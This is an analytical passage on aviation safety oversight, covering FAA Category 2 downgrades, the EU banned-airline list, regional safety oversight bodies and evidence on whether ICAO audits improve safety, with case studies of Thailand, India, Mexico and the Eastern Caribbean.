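An airline that already flies to the United States can keep its existing routes after its country is downgraded to Category 2, although people often call the downgrade a ban. For an airline with no US routes, such as Biman, the downgrade is close to a ban. Biman could serve the United States only through a *wet lease*, in which another airline supplies the aircraft and crew, and that airline's regulator would have to satisfy the FAA. This would be expensive, and Biman's own 787s would have to fly other routes or sit idle.

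The freeze on changes causes most of the harm to an airline that already flies to the United States. If demand rises, the airline cannot add a flight or fly to a new city, while its American competitors on the same route can do both. The longer the rating lasts, the more market share the airline is likely to lose.

Category 2 also affects *codesharing*, in which one airline sells seats under its own flight number on a flight that another airline operates. A passenger in Minneapolis might buy a Delta ticket to Oaxaca and fly the last leg on Aeroméxico. Delta can then sell a destination it does not serve, and Aeroméxico gains American passengers who might never have looked at its website. If a partner's code brings 20 passengers to a daily flight and each pays 150 dollars for that leg, losing them would cut the operating airline's revenue by 3,000 dollars a day, or about 1.1 million dollars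 a year, while its fuel and crew costs would barely change. The real loss would be smaller, because some of those passengers would still book directly with the operating airline. The US partner loses sales as well.

The restrictions cover codeshares because passengers who buy a ticket from an American airline may reasonably expect American standards of safety, whoever operates the aircraft. A foreign airline whose flights carry a US airline's code already undergoes regular safety audits, even if those flights never touch the United States. The FAA's documents are inconsistent about what happens to existing codeshares when a country falls to Category 2. According to the overview, they may continue at their existing level. But when the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, it announced that US airlines could no longer sell tickets under their own names and codes on Mexican-operated flights.

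### The 2022 policy and its suspension

Before September 2022, a Category 1 country faced no formal consequence until the FAA had completed the whole procedure. Its airlines could keep adding US flights while the FAA visited, wrote its report and held final discussions, even if inspectors had found serious problems in the first week. The FAA changed this in two ways with a notice that month.

The FAA gave itself the option of raising concerns with an authority privately and asking for talks, and starting the formal process only if the talks did not resolve them. Once it had notified an authority of its concern and picked the country for reassessment, it would hold the country's direct flights and US codeshares at their current levels. It would also stop accepting that authority's approvals and certificates under any bilateral safety agreement. The FAA justified these limits partly as protection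 against "external pressures to delay safety oversight responsibilities", which suggests that such pressure had been a problem.

The freeze was a heavy measure to impose before anyone had established a deficiency, because it imposed much of Category 2 on the basis of a risk analysis. The notice was also unclear about when the freeze began. In one passage, it began with the notification of a reassessment, and in another, with the informal notification. A government that entered informal talks hoping to avoid trouble could not be sure whether its airlines were already restricted.

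On 16 August 2024 the FAA suspended its 2022 policy. The notice of suspension, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), attributed the decision to the "inquiries and questions" the agency had received. Aviation Daily's *FAA Proposes International Aviation Safety Assessment Changes* attributed it to confusion over the earlier changes. The FAA's March 2013 policy remained in force, so the agency again takes a country off its list after four years without US flights, US codeshares or significant dealings with the agency, instead of the two years set by the 2022 policy.

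The same day, the FAA published a replacement for comment, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), which had no automatic freeze. Instead, a Category 1 country facing reassessment would be listed as Category 1* until the FAA had finished. The asterisk would show the public that a reassessment was under way, without implying that the FAA had found a safety problem or affecting the country's flights. The FAA kept its general power to act immediately on a known danger, including by limiting flights.

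Under the proposal, inspectors would brief the foreign authority orally before the assessment ended, hand over written findings, and hold the final discussions at least 15 days later. After a downgrade, the FAA would supply an outline for a corrective action plan and could help fill it in under a technical assistance agreement. The FAA again proposed a two-year limit for inactive countries and asked whether another period would be better.

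Comments closed on 16 September 2024, and the FAA does not appear to have adopted a final policy since. The timetable's 90-day limit is binding anyway, because Congress had put it into law three months before the notice. The asterisk is not binding, so a country under reassessment keeps a plain Category 1 rating and the right to expand, and travellers learn about the review only if a government or a newspaper reports it.

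### Thailand

ICAO auditors visited Thailand in January 2015 and found that its Department of Civil Aviation was not certifying airlines properly. ICAO confirmed a significant safety concern and notified other governments in March, then published the concern on 18 June, after the 90-day period ended.

In March, Japan and South Korea had already begun refusing new charter flights and other additional services by Thai airlines. Thai AirAsia X and NokScoot, two low-cost airlines that had been counting on Japanese and Korean holiday traffic, had to cancel or rearrange flights. Existing scheduled services mostly continued, so the restrictions closely resembled an American Category 2 freeze, although the two governments based them on ICAO's finding.

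The Thai government replaced the department with the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand on 1 October 2015. On 1 December the FAA placed the country in Category 2. The downgrade had little immediate effect on flights, since Thai Airways had ended its last US route, to Los Angeles, in October. The European Commission reviewed Thailand in December and decided not to ban any of its airlines.

The new authority then reviewed the airlines' operating certificates and made airlines with international flights qualify again. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, but the FAA's downgrade lasted much longer. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), the country list dated 18 April 2025, shows Thailand back in Category 1, more than nine years after the downgrade.

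Some of the difference comes from what each body was judging. ICAO had to confirm that Thailand had dealt with one specific hazard, the certification of airlines, while the FAA required compliance on all eight elements across three annexes. The American case was also less urgent, because no Thai airline was losing US passengers while the country waited. The neighbours' restrictions were probably the stronger incentive to reform, because they had hit airlines in a market those airlines were trying to expand.

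### India and Mexico

India's downgrade was much shorter. ICAO had raised concerns after an audit in December 2012, and the FAA assessed the country in 2013 and moved it to Category 2 on 31 January 2014. The main weakness was staffing at the Indian regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation. It had too few full-time flight operations inspectors and relied heavily on pilots borrowed from the airlines, who then inspected their own employers or their employers' competitors. The government approved 75 new inspector posts days before the announcement, too late to change the result.

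While India was rated Category 2, Air India and Jet Airways kept their US flights but could not add more, and Indian airlines could not start new codeshares with US airlines. The FAA restored India's Category 1 rating on 8 April 2015, a little over 14 months after the downgrade. That December, Air India opened a route from Delhi to San Francisco, which the lower rating would have prevented.

India may have recovered quickly because money and recruitment could solve its main problem. The FAA has since planned a review of India for 16 to 20 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FAA’s Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026).

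Mexico has been downgraded twice, for four months in 2010 and for more than two years from 25 May 2021. Before the second downgrade, the FAA reassessed Mexico's Federal Civil Aviation Agency between October 2020 and February 2021 and reported several failures to meet ICAO's minimum standards. The freeze came while traffic between the two countries was recovering strongly from the pandemic. Delta had to remove its code from Aeroméxico's flights, and the low-cost airlines Volaris and Viva Aerobus could not open US routes they would otherwise have tried. American airlines could still add flights and took much of the growth.

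Mexico needed legislation to get out of Category 2. Its Congress amended the civil aviation law in spring 2023, and the FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September, nearly 28 months after the downgrade.

| Country | Category 2 from | Category 1 again | Length | Main weakness | Effect on airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1 December 2015 | By 18 April 2025 | Over 9 years | Certification of airlines | No US flights to lose; earlier restrictions by Japan and South Korea did more harm |
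| India | 31 January 2014 | 8 April 2015 | 14 months | Too few full-time inspectors | US expansion delayed |
| Mexico | 25 May 2021 | 14 September 2023 | 28 months | Several failures to meet ICAO standards | Loss of US codes and of growth during the recovery in traffic |

Mexico could now face a third downgrade. FAA inspectors reviewed its authority from 10 to 14 August 2026, according to ejecentral's *México enfrenta riesgo de bajar a Categoría 2 en aviación civil* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) reported that they found 21 gaps, which Mexico had until December to close. The country keeps Category 1 until a final decision in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026). Specialists quoted in El Imparcial's *México podría volver a Categoría 2 ante la FAA* (2026) expected a downgrade to reduce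 flight options, slow the growth of Mexican airlines and put pressure on fares. Passengers in both countries would be worse off, because a freeze on Mexican airlines would also reduce the competition that American airlines face.

### The current Category 2 list

On the April 2025 list, nine countries were in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and six Eastern Caribbean island states that share one regulator and one rating. Bangladesh was still in Category 2 when Biman announced its New York plans.

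The other 80 of the 84 entries were in Category 1. In its 2022 notice the FAA cited a similar figure, 90 percent, as broad evidence that the programme works, since two-thirds of the authorities it first assessed had deficiencies. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the list contains only countries with some current connection to the US market, and the FAA removes inactive ones, whichever category they are in. A country whose airlines abandoned the US market after a downgrade would eventually disappear from the list, raising the percentage without any improvement in oversight.

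### The EU air safety list

The EU bans airlines under Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005, which Parliament and the member states adopted in December 2005. The first list of banned airlines followed in March 2006. The EU Air Safety Committee, made up of aviation safety experts from all the member states, normally meets two or three times a year to review the list. The Commission chairs the committee, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, provides technical support. The Commission then decides on any changes to the list, and it can also act between meetings in an emergency.

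*Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) sets common criteria for putting an airline on the EU's list of banned carriers. They cover evidence of serious safety deficiencies in the airline, such as repeated failures in ramp inspections at European airports, and whether the airline and its home authority are able and willing to correct them. Once an airline has corrected the deficiencies, the Commission must take it off the list, provided that no other reason for the ban remains.

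The European Commission can ban a single airline because of that airline's own record, or ban every airline certified by a state whose authority cannot meet its oversight obligations. The Commission says on its website that it may not have details of every operator in such a state, and that any missing from its published list are still banned from flying to the EU.

The Commission can also exempt an airline from a country-wide ban, which the FAA's rating system does not allow. For example, all airlines from Angola are on the list except two. The ban is therefore mainly a judgement of the regulator, but a well-run airline can still earn an exemption.

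The June 2026 update to the EU Air Safety List, the 48th, left 154 airlines under a ban, according to *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), a Commission press release copied on Kurzy.cz. Of these, 126 come from 16 countries whose authorities the EU considers inadequate, among them Nepal, Tanzania, Libya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Another 22 are Russian. The remaining six, from Algeria, Zimbabwe, Venezuela, Iran and Iraq, are banned individually. Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo may fly to the EU only with particular types of aircraft.

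An EU ban is harsher than Category 2 for an airline with existing routes, because it ends them. It covers flights to, from, within and over the EU. Like the United States, the EU lets a restricted airline hire another airline's aircraft and crew, and the hired aircraft may carry the banned airline's branding. The Commission also lists airlines that have never flown to Europe, so that European travellers can avoid them elsewhere. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2023) describes this as a warning to the public. The US rating has no real counterpart to this, because it applies only to US flights and codeshares.

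Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the list for twenty years, from its first edition until the June update. To get the ban lifted, the country's aviation authority had suspended the operating certificates of five local airlines and left seven active, ch-aviation (2026) reported. Supervising fewer airlines may be a more realistic way for a small regulator to improve oversight than finding more inspectors.

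The FAA and the EU can reach different conclusions about the same country. Bangladesh is in Category 2, but none of its airlines is on the EU list. Suriname was in Category 1 in April 2025, and by June 2026 the EU had banned all its airlines. Both judge countries against ICAO standards, so some of the disagreement must come from differences in timing, evidence and how much each tolerates. The FAA can be strict, giving Category 2 for any open finding, because existing flights continue. The Commission can only allow an airline, restrict its fleet or ban it, so it probably holds back where the FAA would not.

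### Are the ratings political?

Governments facing these restrictions have argued that a state or bloc with a large market can use safety as a pretext for protecting its own airlines or punishing a rival. After the 2021 downgrade, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then president of Mexico, insisted that his country had met the requirements and that US airlines would benefit. US airlines did benefit, whether or not Mexico had met the requirements.

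There is some evidence that politics could influence which countries the FAA assesses. The risk factors in its 2022 notice include inquiries from members of Congress and "administrative emphasis items and initiatives" of the Department of Transportation, neither of which measures safety. A senator whose state is home to a competing airline could in principle get a country assessed sooner. The FAA is also part of that department, which negotiates air services with other countries. In October 2025 the department revoked permission for 13 routes of Mexican airlines in a dispute over how Mexico allocates capacity at Mexico City's airports. FAA inspectors arrived in Mexico ten months later. The timing does not make their 21 findings wrong, but Mexican officials would probably suspect a connection.

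Two of the four current entries are countries whose governments are on bad terms with the United States. The FAA downgraded Venezuela in December 2019, seven months after the United States suspended flights between the two countries. It downgraded Russia in April 2022, seven weeks after the United States closed its airspace to Russian aircraft over the invasion of Ukraine. Neither downgrade stopped any flights, because none remained. Russia's downgrade did have a safety basis. That same month, the EU listed 21 Russian airlines because Russia had let them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates.

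The FAA's past downgrades are evidence against the charge of simple favouritism. It put two close allies in Category 2, South Korea in 2001 and Israel in 2008, and it has also downgraded India and Mexico, where American airlines have profitable partnerships. Those airlines lose codeshare sales when a partner's country is downgraded, so not all of the American industry wants a harsh result. ICAO, whose auditors have no American market to protect, had also raised concerns about Thailand and India before the FAA acted.

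The FAA says it measures countries against ICAO's standards rather than its own regulations, uses the same checklist for everyone, and gives each authority a chance to correct its failings before the rating changes. The 2024 law also requires it to use a standard method, train its assessors properly, and rely on data and tools that ensure "transparency and repeatability". But the detailed report goes only to the foreign authority and US officials, and the public sees only a rating of 1 or 2. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether inspectors treated a missing training record the same way in different countries.

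The European system involves more governments in the decision. The June 2026 update was based on the unanimous opinion of experts from all the member states, which makes it difficult for any one government to use the list for its own purposes. In a Commission survey in February and March 2026, 75 percent of Europeans trusted the EU to update the list on safety grounds, without political or economic influence, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). The survey covered the passengers whom the list protects, but not people in countries whose airlines it restricts, such as Nepal and Tanzania.

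The EU also gives airlines more opportunity to contest restrictions. Except in urgent cases, the Commission must let an airline respond before banning it, and the airline can challenge the ban in the EU's courts. A government that considers its Category 2 rating unfair can argue its case in the final discussions or ask for a reassessment, but the FAA decides in both cases.

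## How states pool safety oversight in regional bodies

Kyrgyzstan's regulator reduced its workload by suspending five airlines. A country with only one or two airlines cannot do that, but its civil aviation authority still needs laws, trained inspectors and regular surveillance in every subject that ICAO audits. Several states can share this work through a *regional safety oversight organisation* (RSOO). ICAO counts fifteen on its website, including some loosely organised projects.

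A lack of money and qualified staff is the most common reason ICAO's auditors have found for states failing at oversight, according to ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2011), which advises governments on setting up regional bodies. A small aviation industry generates too little income to pay for a full authority, and other public services compete for the same budget. Government pay may be too low for experienced engineers and pilots, and there may be too little work to occupy them.

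Suppose a country has 22 days of work a year for an airworthiness inspector. It can hire one who is idle for nine-tenths of the year, or do without. Ten such countries together have 220 days of work, enough for about one full-time inspector. A shared inspector also sees many more aircraft, which makes it easier to stay competent. Travel offsets some of the saving, especially among islands.

Pooling can also make inspectors more independent. In a small country, inspectors may well have trained or worked with the pilots they inspect. Even India had to borrow inspectors from its airlines. A regional body can send an inspector from another country. It can also write one set of model regulations and manuals for all its members to adapt. New bodies often begin with this work and take on certification and surveillance as their money and skills grow.

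### From advice to certificates

ICAO distinguishes three levels of delegation, which it set out in ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Oversight System (GASOS) Concept of Operations* (2018).

| Level | What the regional body does | Who makes the final decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice and coordination | Gives expert advice and helps members to work together | The state | The East African agency, CASSOA |
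| 2. Operational assistance | Trains staff, drafts rules or inspects on a state's behalf | The state | The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, for some functions |
| 3. Certification and regulation | Issues certificates or regulations, or runs full accident investigations | The regional body | The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, for some certificates |

Few regional bodies have reached the third level. ICAO's *Basic Information about RSOOs and Other Mechanisms* (2025) lists fifteen bodies, of which only three reported any work at that level: EASA, a committee of Russia and eight other former Soviet states, and a West African unit that issues regulations. Five reported giving only advice. The bodies describe their own activities, and some entries date from 2021, so the list is only a rough guide.

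EASA covers the EU's 27 members and four neighbouring countries. Its powers depend on EU law. The European Parliament and the Council adopt aviation safety rules for the whole EU, and the European Commission adds detailed ones that EASA has proposed. National authorities still issue most licences and certificates under these common rules, but in defined cases, such as approving a new aircraft design, EASA issues them itself. Most other regions have no legislature that could give a shared regulator such powers, so they would find this model hard to copy.

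The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) is much smaller but goes further in one respect, because it does the work of a national authority for Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. ICAO's table does not list ECCAA and instead lists most of its members under the Caribbean Aviation Safety and Security Oversight System (CASSOS), a larger body that only gives advice and also includes countries with their own authorities, such as Jamaica and Guyana.

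The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) falls between these two forms. It began work in 2007 under a treaty and has ten members, including Papua New Guinea and the Cook Islands. PASO's *Audits and Inspections* describes the office's work as tasks that its members have "transferred" to it. Members pay contributions and fees, and the office also receives funding from foreign donors and a World Bank project.

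The East African Community's agency, CASSOA, also dates from 2007 and has eight members, including Kenya, Tanzania and Somalia. Its treaty basis is as formal as PASO's, but it reported only advisory work, so a treaty does not guarantee that a regional body will have much power.

African memberships also overlap. The Comoros, with fewer than a million people, belongs to three regional bodies. The African and Malagasy Civil Aviation Authorities (AAMAC) have 17 member states, 14 of which also belong to one of two other regional bodies in West and Central Africa. To avoid conflict, AAMAC agreed with those bodies to deal only with air navigation. AAMAC helps certify and inspect ASECNA, the agency that provides air traffic services to most of its members. Pooling is especially useful here because each government would otherwise have to inspect the same provider separately.

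### What a state cannot delegate

A government can delegate the work of oversight, but it remains responsible for the result under the Chicago Convention. Ratajczyk explains this by distinguishing between holding sovereign power and exercising it, a distinction Thomas Hobbes made in 1651 about kings who leave business to their officers. Just as the king keeps his right to rule, a state keeps its duties under the convention when a regional inspector carries them out.

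ICAO recognises one exception, Article 83 *bis* of the convention, which lets the state where an aircraft is registered transfer certain duties to the state whose airline operates it. This helps when airlines lease aircraft abroad, but the duties can pass only to another state, not to a regional body.

A state that delegates must therefore keep some staff of its own. If a regional inspector examines a new airline's manuals, maintenance and crew training, but the national authority decides whether to grant the operator certificate, the authority needs someone who can understand the inspector's report, question it and refuse the certificate if necessary. ICAO also expects the state to check that the regional body knows the state's language, its regulations and the kinds of flying done there. The state must have a working system for coordinating with the body and must monitor whether the body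 does its job.

These duties limit the savings. A country that joins a regional body because it cannot employ an airworthiness engineer still needs someone who can judge an engineer's report. A well-trained generalist could probably do this in routine cases, but would be less likely than an engineer to notice when the regional inspector had missed something. Countries that shared an AI testing body would have the same difficulty.

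### One rating for six countries

The ECCAA's members had shared a Category 1 rating from the FAA since 2007. The FAA reviewed the authority in 2019 and made 14 recommendations for keeping the rating, according to a later statement by the region's heads of government carried by Caribbean News Service. On 8 May 2020 the FAA moved all six countries to Category 2. Its announcement listed the usual grounds for a Category 2 rating (FAA, 2020), but ch-aviation reported that the FAA did not explain which of them applied.

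The six countries share a rating because the FAA had only one authority to assess, with one set of inspectors and files. As a result, no member can improve its rating alone. Saint Lucia could offer more money for inspectors, but it would stay in Category 2 until the whole authority met the standards. If a correction required new legislation, six parliaments might have to pass it.

Separate authorities would have confined a failure to one country, but they probably would not have been better. All six tiny regulators might have failed, and perhaps none would have reached Category 1 in the first place. The islands' pooled authority was still small, and pooling does not by itself provide enough inspectors.

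Montserrat, a British territory, belongs to the same regional organisation as the six countries but kept its Category 1 rating because the UK Civil Aviation Authority oversees it. The United Kingdom's rating also covers Anguilla, the British Virgin Islands, and the Turks and Caicos Islands. A small place can evidently get a good rating by relying on a large regulator. An independent government may not want to depend on one foreign state, and that state would have to agree to do the work.

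The six countries were still in Category 2 on the FAA's April 2025 list, almost five years after the downgrade, and no upgrade appears to have followed. Anthony Whittier, the ECCAA's director-general, told a legal seminar that his staff met their US counterparts monthly, although a US government shutdown had forced them to reschedule some meetings, according to Antigua News Room's *ECCAA Says Process Toward Category One Restoration Now Advancing*.

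### The Global Aviation Safety Oversight System

States that rely on regional bodies need to know which ones are competent. ICAO's answer was the Global Aviation Safety Oversight System (GASOS), which a forum of regional bodies supported in Swaziland (now Eswatini) in 2017. ICAO acknowledged in its 2018 plan that problems kept some regional bodies from delivering what states expected.

Under that plan, ICAO would assess an organisation, issue it a recognition certificate, and list it in a public directory with the functions it was competent to perform. Regional bodies, national authorities and accident investigation agencies could all apply, so a small state might have delegated its airworthiness inspections to a neighbour's regulator. USOAP auditors would carry out the assessments, using criteria close to the protocol questions. ICAO would keep monitoring the organisations and could limit,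 suspend or revoke their recognition.

States that delegated to a recognised organisation would face narrower and less detailed USOAP audits. This would have saved ICAO's scarce auditors some work and given governments a reason to delegate. But a lighter audit of the state would have been less likely to discover cases where a regional body wrote good reports that nobody in the national authority read.

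ICAO's Council approved the system in 2019, but only for the first two levels, advice and assistance, according to ICAO's *Implementation Support*. ICAO then replaced recognition with an assessment score. In 2024 it renamed the system the RSOO and RAIO Assessment Programme (RRAP). RAIOs are regional accident investigation bodies. The Assembly endorsed the narrower programme in 2025. The change moves much of the judgement back to states, because each government has to decide what score is sufficient, though ICAO's newsletter *USOAP Insight* (2026) describes it as a refinement. In the newsletter, ICAO also no longer promises lighter audits and mentions only "strengthened synergies" between the two programmes.

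An assessment of a regional body has four stages, according to ICAO's website. The body first applies and states which functions it wants assessed. It then answers a set of assessment questions and supplies evidence. A team visits, checks the evidence and reports any findings. Finally, the body draws up a plan to correct them and comments on the draft report. ICAO issues the score once the body has dealt with the findings sufficiently and ICAO staff have reviewed the report. In a USOAP audit, by contrast, a finding lowers the state's score until ICAO has validated the correction. A regional body's score therefore reflects the corrections it has made, and a body that never makes them may never receive a score.

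ICAO does not appear to have recognised any organisation under the original design. Before the pandemic it ran pilot assessments of PASO and of regional bodies in Central America and West Africa. In October 2024 it completed the first assessment under the revised programme, examining CASSOA only on general criteria and airworthiness. The newsletter that reported this did not give the score. ICAO planned to assess AAMAC by the end of 2026, and PASO discussed an assessment in 2027 at its annual meeting in May 2026.

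ICAO's programme for assessing regional bodies is voluntary, and the bodies that apply pay its costs, although ICAO plans a simpler fee system to attract more applicants. Like ICAO's voluntary assessments of states in the 1990s, the programme will probably provide little information about bodies that do not apply, and a weak body has little reason to pay for a low score. ICAO also has some interest in finding regional bodies competent, because it has promoted them for years and would like them to succeed.

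Liability is another difficulty. If a regional inspector approves an airline's maintenance and one of its aircraft crashes because of a fault the inspector should have found, passengers' families might sue the airline, the state, the regional body or ICAO, which assessed that body. In ICAO's *RRAP Application* (2025), the regional body agrees to defend and compensate ICAO, its staff and its contractors for claims arising from the assessment. A second sentence seems to extend this to claims arising from the body's own work for states, but some words are missing from the printed form.

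The indemnity may not be worth much after a major accident, because a small body funded by members' contributions could not pay large damages. It also gives governments a reason for caution, since their money would ultimately fund the defence. The state itself remains responsible under the convention. However, Ratajczyk found no case law on the related question of whether a state is liable for an accident after failing to report a difference from ICAO's standards, so courts may have little precedent.

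### Money, staff and members' reluctance

Regional bodies often depend for income on governments that joined because they were short of money. CASSOS is funded entirely by member contributions, and PASO relies partly on donors. The Central American agency has steadier income, much of it from the regional corporation that provides air navigation services. In 2013 ICAO added advice on another option, a small safety charge on each passenger. It told governments to attach strict accountability rules, presumably because a charge that only passengers notice is easy to raise or divert.

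The West African Economic and Monetary Union shows how slowly such plans can proceed. In October 2013 it created a civil aviation safety agency for its eight members, to be funded partly by a passenger charge. An ICAO table from August 2025 gave the agency's starting date as "Not yet", and the planned funding had not started either. Since 2019, a regional unit funded by the union's commission has done the work.

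ICAO argues that regional bodies can recruit and keep experts whom a single small state could not. This is plausible, since a regional body can offer full-time work and perhaps better pay, but there is little evidence on how long its staff stay. PASO (2025) reported an encouraging score of 4.0 out of 5 in its first staff engagement survey, but that score does not measure retention. A regional body may also recruit inspectors from its members' own authorities, leaving those authorities with fewer people able to check its reports.

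Members appear reluctant to give up powers, as most bodies in ICAO's table have no authority to issue a certificate. Governments may fear losing control of decisions that affect their national airline, or paying for inspectors who spend most of their time in a larger neighbour. They also know that they will remain responsible for mistakes made by people they do not employ. The Eastern Caribbean downgrade would give them another reason for caution, because the failures of a fully shared authority affect all its members.

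ICAO and EASA held a forum for regional bodies in Georgetown, Guyana, on 29 and 30 September 2026, with many of these problems on the agenda. The programme covered delegation, training and "sustainable financing", according to Kaieteur News' *Delegates from nearly 60 countries in Georgetown for global aviation safety forum* (2026). The main reported result was that ICAO, EASA and the FAA had offered CASSOS money and technical help to become fully operational, a claim made by Guyana's association of aircraft operators in Ignite News' *Aviation Operators Commend Guyana Meetings, Urge Stronger Regional Safety Oversight* (2026). The association was not a party to the offers, and the report gave no sums or dates. CASSOS had by then been operating for 18 years. Later that week its board discussed restructuring and how to secure its finances, according to Kaieteur News' *Guyana takes regional aviation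 lead as CASSOS board meets* (2026).

There appears to be no published evidence that pooling oversight has raised states' audit scores. An effect would be hard to establish, because the states that join tend to have weak oversight and many belong to more than one body. Nepal, Tanzania, Libya, Suriname and the Democratic Republic of the Congo all belong to regional bodies, and the EU bans all their airlines. They might have done even worse alone, but membership has clearly not been enough to prevent the bans. All six states that ICAO had never audited by the end of 2024 are also members of regional bodies, so they have no earlier score to compare with a later one.

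If pooling raises scores, the gains will probably come first in legislation, regulations and guidance, because a regional body can draft these once for everyone. Better scores for surveillance and enforcement would be stronger evidence, because they would require the body's inspectors to visit airlines and the members' authorities to act on the inspectors' findings. A second assessment of PASO would at least let ICAO compare the office with its condition before the pandemic.

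## Whether oversight audits make flying safer

For an audit to make flying safer, ICAO must find weaknesses in a state's oversight, the state must correct them and raise its score, the higher score must reflect a real improvement in how inspectors work, and better inspection must prevent accidents. Any of these steps can fail. A government may raise its score without inspecting airlines any better, and accidents may become rarer for reasons unrelated to inspection. There are therefore three separate questions: whether audits raise scores, whether higher scores mean better oversight, and whether better oversight leads to fewer accidents.

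ICAO wrote in *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2013) that the audit programme had "unquestionably contributed to improving the safety of international civil aviation". Its internal auditors were less sure how to tell whether it had. In 2021, Jackson listed outcome-based indicators of the programme's success and impact among the things ICAO still needed to develop.

### Whether audits raise scores

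The average EI of the 159 states that ICAO had examined under continuous monitoring rose from 62.47 percent in 2014 to 68.67 percent at the end of 2024. Earlier averages were 56 percent in 2008, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008), and 61 percent in 2012, according to ICAO. Each average is higher than the one before, but they cover different groups of states and different editions of the questions, so they are not strictly comparable.

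Part of the rise probably comes from ICAO's use of validations, which can raise a score but not lower it. Jackson counts 161 validations of various kinds and 47 full on-site audits between 2016 and 2020. An average based mostly on validations will tend to rise even if oversight worldwide stays the same, because nobody rechecks answers that have since become wrong. In 2024 ICAO carried out 14 full audits and seven validations, and the average fell slightly from the 69.47 percent ICAO had reported for 2023. The fall is small and the two figures may cover different states, but we would expect a fall if full audits catch declines that validations miss.

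Comparing each state's latest audit with its previous result avoids much of this bias. In ICAO's 89 comparisons, 50 scores rose by an average of 20.76 points and 39 fell by an average of 15.34, for a net gain of about five points per audit. ICAO concluded that states tend to improve with every new audit and credited USOAP with a positive effect.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. About 44 percent of the audits lowered the state's score, and 21 of the 89 lowered it by 15 points or more. An expert group that reviewed the programme found a worse pattern for 2013 to 2017, when 27 audits lowered a state's score and 17 raised it, according to ICAO's *Recommendations Made by the Group of Experts*. If ICAO counted the same way both times, at least 33 of the 50 rises came from audits after 2017, which would be an encouraging change. But there is no comparison group of similar states that ICAO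 did not audit. ICAO also considers previous scores when it chooses whom to audit, and a state that did unusually badly once will often do better the next time even if nothing is done.

The gains are also uneven. Between 2014 and 2024, the average for the five elements that cover laws, organisation, staff and guidance rose from 62.6 to 72.1 percent, while the average for the three that cover licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues rose only from 61.0 to 64.7 percent.

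The most likely explanation is that a government can write a regulation or manual once, but must inspect every airline year after year and enforce its findings against firms that resist. Consultants, donors and regional bodies can draft regulations, but they cannot easily give a regulator the authority to ground the national airline.

The gains do not divide perfectly between paperwork and practice, though. The largest, 14.7 points, was in qualified technical personnel, and training inspectors takes real work. But that element also covers written qualification requirements and training records, and ICAO reports that only 40 percent of states have properly implemented a training programme for their airworthiness inspectors. Primary legislation, the clearest example of a paper requirement, gained only 4.4 points, perhaps because it started highest.

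Regional averages vary even more. In Western and Central Africa, the score for primary legislation rose from 68 to 83 percent, above the world average, but the score for resolving safety issues rose only from 29 to 36 percent, the lowest of any region in 2024. Eastern and Southern Africa also started low but improved in practical work too, with scores rising from 47 to 64 percent for licensing and certification and from 34 to 46 percent for surveillance. In the region covering North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the score for resolving safety issues fell from 64 to 57 percent over the same ten years.

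### Whether downgrades lead to reform

An ICAO finding causes a government some embarrassment, but a poor US rating can cost its airlines money, so one might expect the FAA's assessments to produce more reform. The best-known cases fit this expectation. When downgraded or threatened with a downgrade, Thailand replaced its regulator, India created inspector posts and Mexico amended its aviation law.

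In the Dominican Republic, the threat of losing its Category 1 rating seems to have been enough to get problems fixed. The FAA assessed the country in 2024 for the first time since 2008. According to the tourism minister, David Collado, US State Department officials doubted that it could pass because it had 68 findings to address. DR1's *DR passes US FAA audit for Category 1* (2024) reported that the country kept its rating that August. Collado was describing his own government's success, so he had reason to stress how hard the task had been. He also said that preparations had begun before the FAA set its 30-day deadline, so the country might have fixed some of the problems anyway.

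Other countries, including Bangladesh and the Eastern Caribbean states, have not recovered quickly. A downgrade probably works best on a government that has both an airline eager to expand in the United States and enough money to hire inspectors.

No published study appears to compare audit scores or airline traffic across countries before and after a move to Category 2. Such a study would be possible, since the FAA publishes its ratings and ICAO shares its scores with governments. For now, the evidence consists of individual cases, and people are more likely to write about a country that reformed and regained its rating than about one that left the US market.

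Governments can also satisfy auditors without improving their oversight. The expert group noted that some states, on learning that ICAO was about to raise a significant safety concern, revoked the permissions of the operators concerned. This removes the immediate danger to passengers, but the aviation authority is no better at certifying or supervising operators than before, and the same problem may return when it issues new permissions. The experts therefore recommended assistance and closer monitoring for these states.

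### Whether a high score means good oversight

An audit score is useful only if it reflects the quality of a regulator's work, and the audit questions give one reason to doubt that it does. Of the roughly 1,000 questions the expert group examined, some had little to do with safety oversight, such as those on help for accident victims' families, pandemics and the environmental certification of aircraft. Others repeated each other. Eight dealt with handling amendments to ICAO's annexes, another eight with notifying differences, and 13 with granting exemptions. A state could therefore lose more points for one bad exemptions procedure than for failing to check something more dangerous. The group recommended cutting the number of questions by 10 to 20 percent, and the 2020 edition was about a fifth shorter.

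Authorities can also shape their work to fit the audit questions, as with the air navigation guidance that ICAO found mirrored them. An inspector who visits a design office to see whether it reviews its flight procedures needs to know which procedures to pick, how to check the obstacle data behind them, and what to do if the last review was seven years ago. If the guidance only turns the question into a checklist, the inspector can complete it without checking any approach paths.

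ICAO's results suggest that such documents do not always mislead its auditors. States often publish the rule that reviews must be no more than five years apart, but only 33 percent pass the audit question on whether they ensure that designers maintain and review their procedures. ICAO made its remark about copied guidance only in its chapter on air navigation, so copying may be less common in older audit areas such as airworthiness, where authorities have had longer to develop their own manuals.

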